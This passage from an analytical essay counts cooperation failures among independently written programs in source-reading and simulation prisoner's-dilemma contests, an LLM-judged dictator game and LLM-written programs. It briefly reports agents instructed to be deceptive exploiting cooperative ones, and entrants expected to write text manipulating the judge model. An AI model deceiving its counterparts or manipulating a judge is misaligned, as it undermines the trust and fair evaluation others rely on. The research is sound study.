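| Made by the other 13 | 102 |
| Of those, made towards the 8 | 54 |
| Made by the 13 towards one another | 48 |

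The first figure is the combined score of 619 minus the 420 points that universal defection would have produced. The 97 cooperative moves came from the three unconditional cooperators (60), the coin-tossers (30), Sy's program (4) and Quinn's program (3). Based on their scores, these eight programs received about 90 cooperative moves. They made 36 of those themselves, so about 54 came from the other 13 programs.

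The 13 programs form 78 pairs. Mutual cooperation takes two cooperative moves, so 48 cooperative moves allow at most 24 mutually cooperative pairs. On average, at least 54 of the 78 pairs, or 69%, must have ended without mutual cooperation.

This minimum depends on the two assumptions. Each time a program failed to answer, the true number of cooperative moves was one higher than the number inferred from the scores. The minimum would fall to 56% if nshepperd's program had crashed in all 20 of its games, and to 50% if itaibn's program had also never cooperated. Frequent time-outs by other programs would lower it further, but BloodyShrimp had the impression that there were few programming errors apart from nshepperd's.

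These percentages describe 13 programs with mixed and mostly unrecorded aims, so they don't estimate how often programs written to cooperate fail to do so. Selbram's program alone accounts for 12 of the failed pairs, and BloodyShrimp's trap accounts for an unknown number of others. Counting only programs whose authors described a cooperative aim, at least to some degree, leaves the three pairs formed by Selbram's, nshepperd's and HonoreDB's programs. Selbram's program caused two of these pairs to fail, and nshepperd's probably crashed in the third. But these three authors explained their programs because something had gone wrong with them, so their results would overstate the failure rate.

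The best way to find the actual rate is to start with Mennen's chart and classify the 13 programs from their code. Re-running the contest is also possible but not straightforward. Oesterheld first reported that he couldn't get the programs to work in a later version of the software, then that he thought he had managed it but didn't remember how.

### The entrant who expected the others to fail

One of the entrants who chose an unconditional cooperator after reading the public discussion expected it to do well because other programs would cooperate with such a simple program but might fail to cooperate with each other. The entrant said afterwards that the hypothesis was wrong but had been worth testing.

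The prediction had two parts, and the entrant did not say which was wrong. The scores suggest it was the first. In the re-run, about 13 of an unconditional cooperator's 20 opponents cooperated with it. Two of those were the other unconditional cooperators, so only about 11 of the remaining 18 programs cooperated. The unconditional cooperator averaged 26 points, below the field's average of 29.5, and would have needed about 15 cooperative opponents to match the field.

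The scores fit the second part well, that the other programs might fail with each other. Even on the more generous assumptions above, about half of the pairs among the 13 remaining programs failed to reach mutual cooperation. The entrant's concession shows that being easy to cooperate with was not a winning strategy in this field, which contained several programs written to exploit unconditional cooperators. It is no reason to think that the conditional cooperators cooperated with each other.

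## Counting failures when programs can simulate each other over many rounds

In August 2014, a LessWrong user called tetronian2 announced a follow-up to Mennen's contest, this time with repeated games. The programs, called bots, played 100-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and their authors knew the length in advance. A bot could not read its opponent's source code, but it could run the opponent from any history of past moves and see its next move. Each bot had 5 seconds to choose its own move.

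Ana and Ben's failure can't happen under these rules, because a bot that never sees its opponent's text can't reject the opponent over a variable name. But a simulation shows only what the opponent does in the situations the bot tests. It would take millions of simulations to tell an unconditional cooperator from a bot that defects once in ten million moves.

In each stage of a tournament, every remaining bot played one match against every other, and the lower-scoring half dropped out. This continued until one bot was left or the survivors tied. Tetronian2 ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

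The eleven bots had only ten authors because one entrant submitted SimpleTFTseer, then asked tetronian2 to replace it with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot (VOFB), and both went in by mistake. Tetronian2 offered to write the code for entrants who didn't know Haskell, the contest's language, and did so for at least one.

Many of the bots build on tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. After the contest, a participant ran the bots against copies of themselves, which the tournament had not done. The last column of the table shows how often each bot survived the first stage.

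| Bot | What it did | Against a copy of itself | Survived first stage, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheeseBot | Tried several simulation-based strategies and used the first that applied | Cooperated | 1,000 |
| DMRB | Tit for tat against bots that ran simulations, otherwise whatever earned most points | Cooperated | 1,000 |
| SimHatingTitForTat | Tit for tat, but punished any earlier departure from tit for tat | Cooperated | 1,000 |
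| SwitchBot | Modified tit for tat | Cooperated | 1,000 |
| TwoFacedTit | Tit for tat with a last-round defection, unless the opponent seemed to be simulating it | Cooperated | 999 |
| VOFB | Never forgave a defection, and defected if simulations showed it would go unpunished | Cooperated | 968 |
| TatForTit | Complex simulation-based strategy | Cooperated | 36 |
| SimpleTFTseer | Harsh tit for tat that simulated the opponent's last-round move | Cooperated | 0 |
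| AnderBot | Similar to tit for tat, with random defections and no simulation | Cooperated until a random defection, then defected | 0 |
| Pip | Almost 500 lines that sorted opponents into types | Always defected | 0 |
| DefectBot | Always defected | Always defected | 0 |

### What the final leaves out

In 963 of the 1,000 tournaments, CheeseBot, DMRB and VOFB reached the final, cooperated with one another in every round and tied with 600 points each. TatForTit won 32 tournaments, and CheeseBot and DMRB tied in the remaining 5.

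The finalists all cooperated with each other, but the final alone understates how often these programs fail to cooperate. Two bots that defect on each other for a whole match get 100 points each instead of 300, so elimination tends to remove the bots that fail. The finalists account for 3 of the 55 pairs in the first stage, and they reached the final largely because they cooperated.

Running the tournament 1,000 times does not fix this. Most of the bots made no random choices, so most tournaments replayed the same matches. A failure rate has to come from the first stage, the only one in which every bot played every other.

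### How a defection planned for round 100 spoiled round 1

SimpleTFTseer and DMRB each cooperated with copies of themselves, and DMRB went on to tie for first place. Against each other they defected. DMRB's author worked out why after reading the results:

1. In round 1, SimpleTFTseer simulates what DMRB will do in round 100 of their match.
2. In the simulated round 100, DMRB tests whether SimpleTFTseer runs simulations, by seeing whether it answers within a time limit against an opponent that never finishes. SimpleTFTseer has no later round left to look at, so it doesn't simulate anything and answers quickly.
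3. DMRB therefore classifies it as an opponent that can't anticipate a defection, and picks the move that earns the most points. In the last round, that move is to defect.
4. The simulation returns a defection, so SimpleTFTseer defects in round 1.
5. In the real match DMRB classifies SimpleTFTseer as a bot that does simulate, so it plays tit for tat and copies the defection. Neither bot goes back to cooperating.

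If SimpleTFTseer had ignored the last round, it would have lost 3 points out of 300 to DMRB's defection. Because it tried to prevent that loss, both bots lost about 200 points.

DMRB's author considered defecting in the last round against bots that simulate, but decided against it because those bots could foresee it. However, DMRB classified its opponent afresh in each round, and SimpleTFTseer simulated in round 1 but not in round 100. Neither author could have found this mismatch by testing a bot against itself.

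The principle behind SimpleTFTseer is sound. One participant described a bot that defects forever after any defection and that, in round 98, simulates rounds 99 and 100 and defects if the opponent will defect in either. The best strategy against that bot is to cooperate in all 100 rounds. Defecting in round 98 or earlier gains 2 points and then loses at least 4, and planning to defect in round 99 or 100 makes the bot defect from round 98 onwards. The participant thought that many different bots could follow this principle and cooperate with each other, and CheeseBot, DMRB and VOFB are good evidence for that. Unlike those bots, SimpleTFTseer looked ahead from the first round, so a single bad prediction spoiled the whole match.

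### The outcome of each pair

Tetronian2 published the code and a round-by-round log of every match. Participants who went through the logs described eight pairs of bots in enough detail to count how often both cooperated. The table shows the last round separately.

| Pair | Mutual cooperation in rounds 1–99 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CheeseBot and DMRB | 99 | Both cooperated |
| CheeseBot and VOFB | 99 | Both cooperated |
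| DMRB and VOFB | 99 | Both cooperated |
| DMRB and SimHatingTitForTat | 99 | Only DMRB defected |
| DMRB and TatForTit | 98 | Both defected |
| CheeseBot and TatForTit | 97 | Both defected |
| VOFB and TatForTit | 0 | Both defected |
| DMRB and SimpleTFTseer | 0 | Both defected |

VOFB beat TatForTit by 104 points to 99. That score is possible only if VOFB alone defected in one round and both programs defected in the other 99. VOFB defected whenever its simulations suggested that the opponent would not punish a defection, and also whenever a simulation failed to finish. Either could have started the run of defections.

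The eight bots that cooperated with themselves form 28 pairs, or 27 excluding the pair by the same author. At least 2 of the 27 failed completely, or 7%. The true figure is probably higher. Tetronian2 wrote that the high-scoring bots almost always cooperated with one another but defected against four others, including SimpleTFTseer. If SimpleTFTseer failed against all six bots by other authors, and VOFB and TatForTit were the only other pair to fail completely, the rate is 7 out of 27, or 26%.

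SimpleTFTseer's author had meant to withdraw it. Without it, there are 21 pairs and one known complete failure, a rate of 5%. The author thought the mistake had made little difference to the contest. That may be true of the ranking, but this one entry could have raised the failure rate from 5% to 26%.

Self-play determines which bots are in the pool for these figures, because the contest didn't record what the bots' authors wanted. CheeseBot's author wanted to score as many points as possible against as many opponents as possible, and VOFB was built to exploit weak bots. Both cooperated with the other finalists because they calculated that defecting would be punished.

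### Defections near the end

Defections in the last two or three rounds were common because the number of rounds was fixed. Against tit for tat, a bot that defects only in round 100 wins by 302 points to 297. The best reply to that bot is to defect from round 99, the best reply to that is to defect from round 98, and so on back to the first round.

TatForTit defected before two of the finalists did, in round 99 against DMRB and in round 98 against CheeseBot. CheeseBot's author had expected the bot to predict this and defect in round 97, and didn't know why it hadn't. If it had, the two bots would have cooperated for even fewer rounds.

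By defecting early against CheeseBot, TatForTit scored 298 points, 2 fewer than it would have by cooperating throughout, but held CheeseBot to 293. It also beat DMRB, 300 to 295. After VOFB dropped out in the first stage, these margins won TatForTit the tournament, with 598 points in the three-bot stage against 595 and 593 for the other two. Oesterheld warned that ranked contests can reward this kind of spite.

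In the six pairs that started cooperating, both bots cooperated in at least 97 of the 100 rounds, so the late defections had little effect on their scores. A commenter offered $20 to anyone who would re-run the contest without telling the bots the match length, which would have shown how much of the defection happened because they knew when the match would end. Tetronian2 had chosen a fixed 100 rounds out of curiosity about what entrants would do with it.

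### Programs that never defect first

In a repeated game without simulation, authors can guarantee cooperation with each other without knowing anything about each other's code. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect. Two nice programs cooperate in every round, and the proof is a short induction:

1. Before round 1, nobody has defected. A defection in round 1 would be a first defection, so neither program makes one.
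2. Suppose both programs have cooperated in every round up to round n. A defection in round n + 1 would again be a first defection, so neither program makes one.
3. Both programs therefore cooperate in round 1, in round 2, and in every round after that.

The proof doesn't depend on how either program punishes or forgives, or on whether their authors know of each other. One program could forgive everything and the other nothing, and they would still cooperate. Independent authorship alone therefore causes no failures among nice programs. The proof does assume that every program returns a move and that each move is carried out as intended.

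The one-shot game has no equivalent, because without earlier rounds the only program that is never the first to defect is one that never defects. A conditional cooperator has to act on a prediction of what the other program will do, and two such predictions can support each other in cooperation or in defection, as FairBot and its mirror image show. Repetition settles this by making cooperation the starting point and letting programs respond to what has actually happened.

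Simulation brings the problem back into the repeated game. SimpleTFTseer punished a defection that happened only in a simulation, so it was the first to defect in the real match. DMRB wasn't nice either, since it could defect first in the last round. A program can avoid this kind of failure by responding only to moves its opponent has actually made, but it then loses a few points at the end to bots like TatForTit.

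### Axelrod's second tournament

Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma around 1980. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both. The second had 63 strategies, and the entrants didn't know how long the matches would be. The code of the submitted strategies survives, but the final code that ran the tournament does not. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original strategies running again and reran the tournament 25,000 times.

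Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Across all matches, the strategies cooperated 75% of the time. The top performers cooperated almost perfectly with one another, as we would expect from the induction if most of them were nice. Most strategies that cooperated less than half the time ranked at the bottom.

The surviving code allows a more exact check on one pair. Tit for tat repeats the opponent's last move, which the tournament sets to cooperation before round 1. An entry called Champion cooperates for ten rounds, plays tit for tat for fifteen, and then defects only if the opponent has just defected and two other conditions hold. Neither program defects first, so they cooperate in all 755 rounds of their five matches.

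Knight and colleagues found that Champion had a bug that carried its count of the opponent's cooperative moves over from one match to the next. The bug does no harm against a nice opponent, because Champion consults the count only after a defection. Niceness therefore protects against some programming errors as well as differences in design. In the 2013 contest, by contrast, a bug made nshepperd's program crash against the opponents it was meant to cooperate with.

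The 75% figure is a poor guide to what other authors would do. Entrants to the second tournament knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or worked well with it. When Knight and colleagues combined the original entries with 209 newer strategies, the cooperation rate fell to 63% and the best of Axelrod's entries came 16th. Knight argues in a blog post with the same title as the paper (2025) that the original field suited tit for tat unusually well and that generalising from it is a mistake. The induction holds in any field, but the number of authors who write nice programs varies.

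### What noise does

Noise occasionally flips a program's move, which breaks the induction at its first step. Suppose two tit-for-tat programs are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other defects in response, while the first cooperates because the other had just cooperated. They then take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting.

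The effect is easy to calculate. If each move flips with probability p, the probability that a given program cooperates in round t is

(1 + (1 − 2p)^t) / 2

The two programs' moves in a given round depend on separate sets of accidents, so the probability that both cooperate is the square of the probability that one does. If each move has a 1% chance of an accident, two copies of tit for tat both cooperate in only 44% of rounds over a 151-round match, the average length in Axelrod's tournament. In a very long match the share falls toward 25%, however rare the accidents are.

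A more forgiving rule prevents most of this. If both programs cooperate after a third of the other's defections, chosen at random, they both cooperate in about 94% of rounds at the same noise level. Without noise, both the forgiving pair and the strict pair would cooperate in every round.

In the reconstruction, 1% noise lowered the average cooperation rate from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat lost first place. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time and tit for tat 70%. Borufsen's entry, which has rules for escaping alternating defections and for recovering from mutual defection, finished ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues add that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many authors would have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the noise.

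The 2014 contest had unintended noise because a simulation's result could depend on how fast the computer was running. In one of the 1,000 tournaments, VOFB defected on TwoFacedTit in round 43 for no apparent reason, and both bots defected for the remaining 57 rounds. In another, TwoFacedTit did the same to VOFB in round 50. TwoFacedTit makes no random choices, so a participant attributed its defection to unusual processing times.

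Before the deadline, another participant had found that the contest's time limits did not work properly when one simulation ran inside another. Because of this fault, a test program that was supposed to do the opposite of whatever its opponent did had beaten one of the example bots by 500 points to 0. The person who traced the fault proposed a fix but warned that some dependence on timing would remain. Two failures in 1,000 matches is a low rate, but programs that punish a single defection forever turn each failure into half a match of mutual defection.

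### Programming exercises

Classrooms and workshops would be a good source of further data, since a teacher can ask for cooperative programs and record what each student intended. evhub's *prisoner* (2015), a Python package for running competitions between programs, lets each bot run its opponent's function. Matches last about 100 rounds, and the lowest-scoring bots drop out until all the survivors tie.

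One of the package's example bots is a mimic program with a line that makes an unconditional cooperator take over if time runs out. The package counts a bot that runs out of time as defecting, so an author who left out that line would have a bot that defects against its own copy.

evhub's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition* (2015), a companion repository, points entrants to the instructions but reports no results. Other courses use the ordinary repeated game. In CS51's *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, for example, students' strategies play ten matches of 50 to 100 rounds against every strategy, including their own. No class or workshop appears to have published results for programs that read or simulate each other, so the contests of 2013 and 2014 remain the main record of how such programs fare when people write them by hand.

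## Strategies written in plain language and judged by a language model

The crashes and time-outs in the 2013 contest came from the code, not from the ideas behind it. A strategy written in plain prose can't crash or time out, but someone has to work out what it implies for a particular opponent. Glass (2026) uses a language model for this in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*.

The name comes from the dictator game, an economics experiment in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In this version every player submits a short text that explains how it would treat other players, and a round works as follows:

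1. One text acts as the dictator and another as the recipient, with 60 units to divide.
2. A language model, the judge, receives the rules and both texts. Its instructions are to apply the dictator's text and to use the recipient's only where the dictator's rule depends on it.
3. The judge writes out its reasoning and returns either "share", which gives each side 30, or "take", which gives the dictator all 60.

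Each text plays the dictator once against every text, including a copy of itself, so nine texts make 81 rounds. Any two different texts meet twice, with the roles swapped. The main judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The software allowed up to three attempts to get a usable answer from the judge and always got one, so the results contain nothing like the crashes and time-outs of the programming contests.

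### How sharing compares with cooperating

Glass values v units at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The table shows each player's total payoff over its two rounds with an opponent, with the row player's first.

| | Opponent shares | Opponent takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| **Takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so sharing can stand for cooperating and taking for defecting, but the match is loose.

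The benefit of mutual sharing comes entirely from the logarithm. Two players who share get 30 units in each round, and two who take get 60 in one round and 0 in the other. The totals are the same, so mutual sharing would have no advantage if every unit were worth the same. Glass acknowledges this and shows that the advantage exists for any player to whom each extra unit is worth less than the last.

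The temptation to defect is also weaker than usual. If we rescale the payoffs so that mutual sharing is worth 3 and mutual taking 1, taking from a sharer earns about 3.5 instead of the usual 5, and the sharer gets about 0.5 instead of 0. Compared with mutual sharing, a one-sided outcome lowers the pair's total payoff by half as much as mutual taking does. With the usual payoffs, it lowers the total by only a quarter as much, so one-sided outcomes deserve more weight here.

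The judge also makes the two decisions separately, so when it applies a rule such as "share if the recipient would share with me", it predicts the other decision without seeing it. The two decisions could contradict each other, although in the published results they never did for the one strategy that uses exactly this rule.

### The nine strategies and their decisions

The nine texts total about 500 words. Two ignore the recipient, and the other seven are conditional.

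| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if and only if the recipient would share with Mirror |
| Coalition (in full, "Cooperation coalition") | Share with those who share only with cooperators. Take from selfish strategies and from any that are generous to selfish ones |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as the recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator |
| CC (in full, "Conditional cooperator") | Share with conditional cooperators, and treat doubtful cases as conditional cooperators |
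| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative and would share with more than their own copies |
| Universalizability | Share if a population of copies of the recipient would mostly share with one another |
| Intelligence | Share with strategies whose treatment of a recipient depends on its text in a way that a simple script couldn't reproduce |
| Generous | Always share |
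| Selfish | Always take |

The next table gives the judge's decision in all 81 rounds, with S for share and T for take. Each row is a dictator and each column a recipient, in the same order.

| Dictator | Mir | Coa | Chi | CC | Ant | Uni | Int | Gen | Sel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T |
| **Coalition** | S | S | T | S | T | T | T | T | T |
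| **Chivalry** | S | T | S | T | S | S | T | S | T |
| **CC** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | T |
| **Anti-exploiter** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T |
| **Universalizability** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T |
| **Intelligence** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | T |
| **Generous** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| **Selfish** | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |

The published scores can be used to check the table. A strategy that takes in all nine of its rounds as dictator scores 9 × ln 61, or 37.00, from those rounds. Each share it gives lowers its score by 0.68, and each share it receives adds 3.43. Mirror gives eight shares and receives eight, so it scores 59.06 and comes first. Coalition gives three and receives seven, for a score of 59.01. Chivalry came third with 57.65, and Selfish came last with 40.43.

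### Counting the 21 pairs

Glass doesn't report a failure rate, but the table contains everything needed to count one. The seven conditional strategies form 21 pairs:

- In 15 pairs, both strategies share.
- In 5 pairs, only one shares. Coalition takes from Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence, which all share with it. Chivalry takes from CC and Intelligence, which both share with it.
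- In 1 pair, Coalition and Chivalry, both take.

The failure rate is 1 in 21 (5%) if only mutual taking counts as failure, and 6 in 21 (29%) if one-sided outcomes count too. All six failures involve Coalition or Chivalry, so removing a single strategy would change the rate considerably. The two still finished second and third. Coalition gained from its one-sided outcomes, because taking from a strategy that shares scores higher than sharing with it.

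The choice of pool matters as much as the choice of outcome. All seven conditional strategies pass the self-play test because they share with copies of themselves. But three of them (Coalition, CC and Intelligence) fail the test of sharing with an unconditional cooperator because they take from Generous.

| Pool | Pairs | Both share | One-sided | Both take | Failure rate, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
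| Seven conditional strategies | 21 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| The same seven and Generous | 28 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 32% |
| The four conditional strategies that share with Generous | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Adding Generous slightly lowers the rate of mutual taking, since Generous never takes, but raises the total failure rate because three of the seven strategies exploit it. No failures remain under the stricter test. This is weak evidence of compatibility, because the test removes Coalition and every strategy that Chivalry objects to, so none of the remaining strategies disagree.

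The texts describe the strategies' aims, which the programs of 2013 rarely did. Coalition's plan is to share with cooperative strategies and take from generous ones, so a strict reader could exclude it for planning to exploit the generous ones. It belongs in the pool if the question is whether conditional cooperators cooperate with each other, because PrudentBot is a conditional cooperator and is also designed to exploit unconditional cooperators.

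### Why Coalition and Chivalry take from each other

Both strategies share with cooperators who are careful about whom they share with, and both take from Selfish. They differ over unconditional cooperators. Coalition takes from them because their generosity keeps selfish strategies profitable, while Chivalry treats them as innocents and takes from anyone who would exploit them.

The judge's reasoning in the two rounds is public, in transcripts that call Coalition "hard-line" and give its text in slightly different words. In *Round 32*, Chivalry is the dictator:

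1. Chivalry's rule is to adopt the recipient's strategy and apply it to an opponent who always shares.
2. Coalition's text classes any strategy that shares unconditionally as "overly generous".
3. Coalition takes from overly generous strategies, so Chivalry takes from Coalition.

In *Round 20*, the roles are reversed. The judge first works out, by the same steps, that Chivalry would take from Coalition. It then notes that Chivalry discriminates between opponents and would share with a cooperative strategy that treated innocents well. But Coalition's text defines any strategy that won't share with Coalition as selfish, and Coalition takes from selfish strategies.

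This failure differs from the two-solutions problem, in which a pair could consistently either cooperate or defect. Chivalry's decision depends only on how Coalition treats an unconditional cooperator, and Coalition's text settles that. Chivalry therefore takes, and Coalition then has to take as well. A more charitable judge couldn't get the pair to cooperate without disregarding one of the texts.

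Chivalry and Coalition would fail to cooperate even in a contest without the unconditional cooperator Generous, because Chivalry reacts to what Coalition would do to such a strategy. Glass concludes that two strategies can both be conditionally cooperative, and written for moral reasons, and still fail to cooperate. He adds that having only two options increases the loss. If a dictator could divide the money in any proportion, it could express disapproval by keeping slightly more than half, which he estimates would cut the loss by more than a factor of ten. The prompts in an example tournament he ran did allow any division. In *Round 13* of that tournament, for instance, Anti-exploiter splits the 60 units equally with Intelligence.

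### How much of the result comes from the judge

The results for the 21 pairs depend on the judge as well as the strategies. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, Glass had two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, decide all 81 rounds. Sol's decisions matched the table in 79 rounds and Fable's in 78, and the two models matched each other in 76. In every round, the decision in the table is the majority decision of the three judges.

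Claude Opus 4.8 made eight of the decisions credited to Fable, all involving Chivalry's text, which set off Fable's cybersecurity filters by mistake. Without the substitute, those rounds would have had no answer, much as if a program had crashed.

The agreement rates overstate how reliable the judges were on the pairs that matter here. In many of the 81 rounds there is nothing to interpret, such as the 18 in which Generous or Selfish is the dictator. At least one judge dissented from the table in five of the 42 decisions (12%) that the conditional strategies make about one another, and in none of the other rounds.

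Glass describes the five disputed questions without saying which judge dissented on which. They were whether Intelligence counts as a reciprocal cooperator, whether Coalition should take from Anti-exploiter, whether Coalition should take from Universalizability, how Chivalry should treat CC, and how CC should treat Chivalry. Reversing some of these decisions would turn a failure into a success, and reversing others would do the opposite. Neither of the other judges dissented more than three times, so a single judge's count must lie between 3 and 7 failures out of 21 (14% to 33%), with one or two cases of mutual taking. None of the disputes concerns Coalition against Chivalry, so all three judges found that both take.

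These comparisons measure how much different models disagree, but not whether the same model would give the same answer twice, because each judge answers only once per round. A pair that shares in nine runs out of ten could therefore appear in the table simply as a success.

All three judges also settled circular cases, such as one Mirror meeting another, in favour of cooperation. Glass prints one example in full, in which Mirror is the dictator and Universalizability the recipient:

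1. To apply Mirror, the judge asks whether Universalizability would share with Mirror.
2. Universalizability would share if a population of Mirrors would share with one another.
3. Each of those Mirrors shares if the others do, so the texts alone do not settle the question.
4. The judge compares Mirror to tit for tat, treats sharing as the natural outcome between two reciprocal strategies, and returns "share".

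He agrees that logic doesn't force this answer but defends it as what the writer of such a text most likely intended. If the circle resolved to taking, a reciprocal strategy would punish the opponents it was written to reward. Still, he calls the choice "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy".

At least two of the 15 successes, Mirror with Universalizability and Mirror with Coalition, depend on that disposition. Mirror with Coalition does because Coalition shares with Mirror only if Mirror would share with it. If the judge broke circles by taking, both pairs would end in mutual taking, bringing the totals to 3 cases of mutual taking (14%) and 8 failures overall (38%).

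Authors can settle the matter in the strategy's text. CC includes an instruction to treat doubtful cases as conditional cooperators, which serves the same purpose as the cooperative last move in a mimic program. Chivalry avoids the circularity because its condition concerns a fixed third party. This is worth doing because a strategy loses 3.43 when its opponent doesn't share, about five times the 0.68 it saves by not sharing itself.

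A single judge also reads both texts in each pair. If Ana's and Ben's agents used different models to interpret each other's texts, a disagreement between the models could produce a one-sided outcome that neither text called for. The three judges agreed on every round involving Mirror, which is encouraging, but they may have done so because they learned from the same literature on tit for tat. Another model might not resolve a circular case the same way.

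### What happens when authors adapt to one another

A plain count gives all seven conditional strategies equal weight, although people would probably write some of them far more often than others. Glass models how the mix might change if people favoured whichever strategies earned the most. He starts with a random mix of the nine strategies and calculates each one's average payoff R against that mix. Each strategy's share of the next mix is proportional to e^(20R), and the process repeats until the mix settles.

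About 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes ended with Mirror, Coalition and CC at one third each. The rest ended with Mirror at 30%, Chivalry at 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous at 17% each. In the table, every pair within either group shares both ways, so the failure rate falls almost to zero.

Cooperation is much less common between the groups. Mirror belongs to both and cooperates with every member of each. The other two members of the first group and the other four of the second make eight pairs, six of which fail to cooperate. Coalition fails with all four, and CC fails with Chivalry and Generous. Barasz and colleagues' image of incompatible cliques fits these groups too, although the members of each clique here share a view about unconditional cooperators rather than code.

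In the model, whichever view is common at the start has the advantage. Authors who have never seen one another's entries can't adapt in this way, but Glass suggests that they could reason through the same steps, each considering what the others would find worth submitting. If so, the result would depend on the strategies each author began by imagining. The second group also disappears if about 11% of authors care about everyone's total payoff instead of their own, so in a mixed community the model predicts the first group and very few failures.

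### Who wrote the strategies

There is little evidence that different people wrote these strategies. Glass describes his pool as a mix of strategies submitted to his tournaments and strategies he elicited from AI models. He doesn't say which of the nine came from which source, and he reports no separate results for outside entrants.

The organiser had invited the public to submit strategies in late 2025, when an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was the judge. But at least six of the nine strategies appear in the example tournament, some under other names. Its *Round 14*, for example, matches "friend-to-all" with "tiger", which correspond to Generous and Selfish. This suggests that the organiser, or models he prompted, supplied most of the texts, although an entrant could have written any of them.

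He also chose the nine as archetypes, to cover different kinds of condition, so the set has no duplicates. A real field might contain ten versions of Mirror and a single Chivalry, which would lower the failure rate. But one person's selection may also leave out strategies that clash in ways nobody has thought of.

The rules also forbid secret handshakes (code words that strategies use to recognise allies), which rules out the plain-language equivalent of Ana's text comparison. One reader of the invitation predicted that entrants would write text to manipulate the judge whatever the opponent's strategy was. The organiser responded by reviewing entries by hand and rejecting clear attempts, but no one would screen strangers' agents this way.

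The six failures are therefore best read as examples of how cooperative strategies can clash. The 5% and 29% figures describe this set of texts and are not estimates for independent authors.

A small "open-prompt" prisoner's dilemma tournament run by Oesterheld might have come closer. The name suggests that players submitted prompts for a language model and that opponents could read them. Oesterheld mentions the tournament in a piece for the Cooperative AI Foundation and says he paid a cash prize to the top-ranked strategy. He doesn't describe the rules, entries or results there, so it adds no pairs to the count.

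## Programs written by language models

Language models can both write and judge programs, which makes source-reading games cheap to run. Mennen's contest produced 21 programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's main experiment needed 1,200 for the prisoner's dilemma alone, and they put the cost of everything in their paper at under $50.

### How well models read code

Before asking models to write programs, the researchers tested whether models could understand them. They gave 12 models the 239 programs mentioned earlier and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 88%. Comments and names helped little. o4-mini scored 88% on code without comments or meaningful class names, and still scored 84% when random strings replaced every name. Weaker models improved a lot when they reasoned step by step. Mistral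 Small, for example, went from 40% to 80%.

Nobody could reliably score 100% on this test, because some of the programs make random choices. The 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

An 88% score would affect the failure rate if programs could consult a model during the game. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes something similar, with language models as "approximate interpreters" of the other player's code. Suppose two programs each consult a model and cooperate only if the model classifies the other as cooperative. If each model is right 88% of the time and the errors are independent, both programs cooperate in 77% of games, only one does in 21%, and both defect in 1%. These figures are only illustrative because the 88% doesn't show how often the model mistakes a cooperative program for an uncooperative one.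 The test is also easier than the real problem because its opponent always cooperates, so the model never has to work out what two programs will do when each depends on the other.

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's own games, programs couldn't consult a model. They could only search and parse the opponent's text with ordinary Python tools.

### Cooperative pairs in the Kimi-K2 experiment

Two agents, both running on the Kimi-K2 model, each wrote a Python program to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against the other's program. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new versions. Each run went through ten versions, and there were ten runs for each combination of instructions. Alongside the selfish and deceptive instructions, a cooperative one told the agent to maximise its score "in most highly cooperative manner available to you" and to defend itself if exploited.

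Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner present the payoffs in a chart instead of a table. They report that every kind of agent did best when paired with a cooperative one, and that selfish and deceptive agents moderately exploited cooperative agents. They don't give a cooperation rate for the cooperative pairs, and the payoffs alone would allow only a rough estimate.

Only the first of the ten versions resembles the work of strangers, because neither agent has yet seen anything the other has written. From the second version on, each agent's prompt contains the opponent's previous program and the full history of the match. An agent that was defected on can see why and fix the problem, which Ana and Ben could not do. Even an exact rate for all ten versions would therefore be the wrong figure, and only ten of the cooperative pairs' 100 matches are relevant.

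Programs in the first version also used their opponent's code the most, and that use then fell sharply. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured it by tracing the contents of the variable that held the code through assignments, function calls and conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma the programs also became simpler, as the agents found that variants of tit for tat did nearly as well as anything else. A cooperation rate averaged over all ten versions would therefore mostly describe programs that respond to past moves, and two such programs cooperate easily if neither defects first.

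The two cooperative agents used the same model and the same instruction, so their programs differed only because the model's output varies from one attempt to the next. The experimenters also fixed the function's name and the names of its inputs, which rules out the mismatch that made Ana's and Ben's programs defect. The ten first-version matches are therefore useful evidence about two people who give the same model the same request, but much weaker evidence about people who use different models or ask for different things.

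### Ten pairs that never saw each other's code

A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of later versions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for programs that cooperate with similar programs without requiring an exact match. In each of ten runs, the model wrote two programs separately, which then played one 20-round match. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated in 305 of 306 moves.

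These two figures are enough to work out the failure rate almost exactly:

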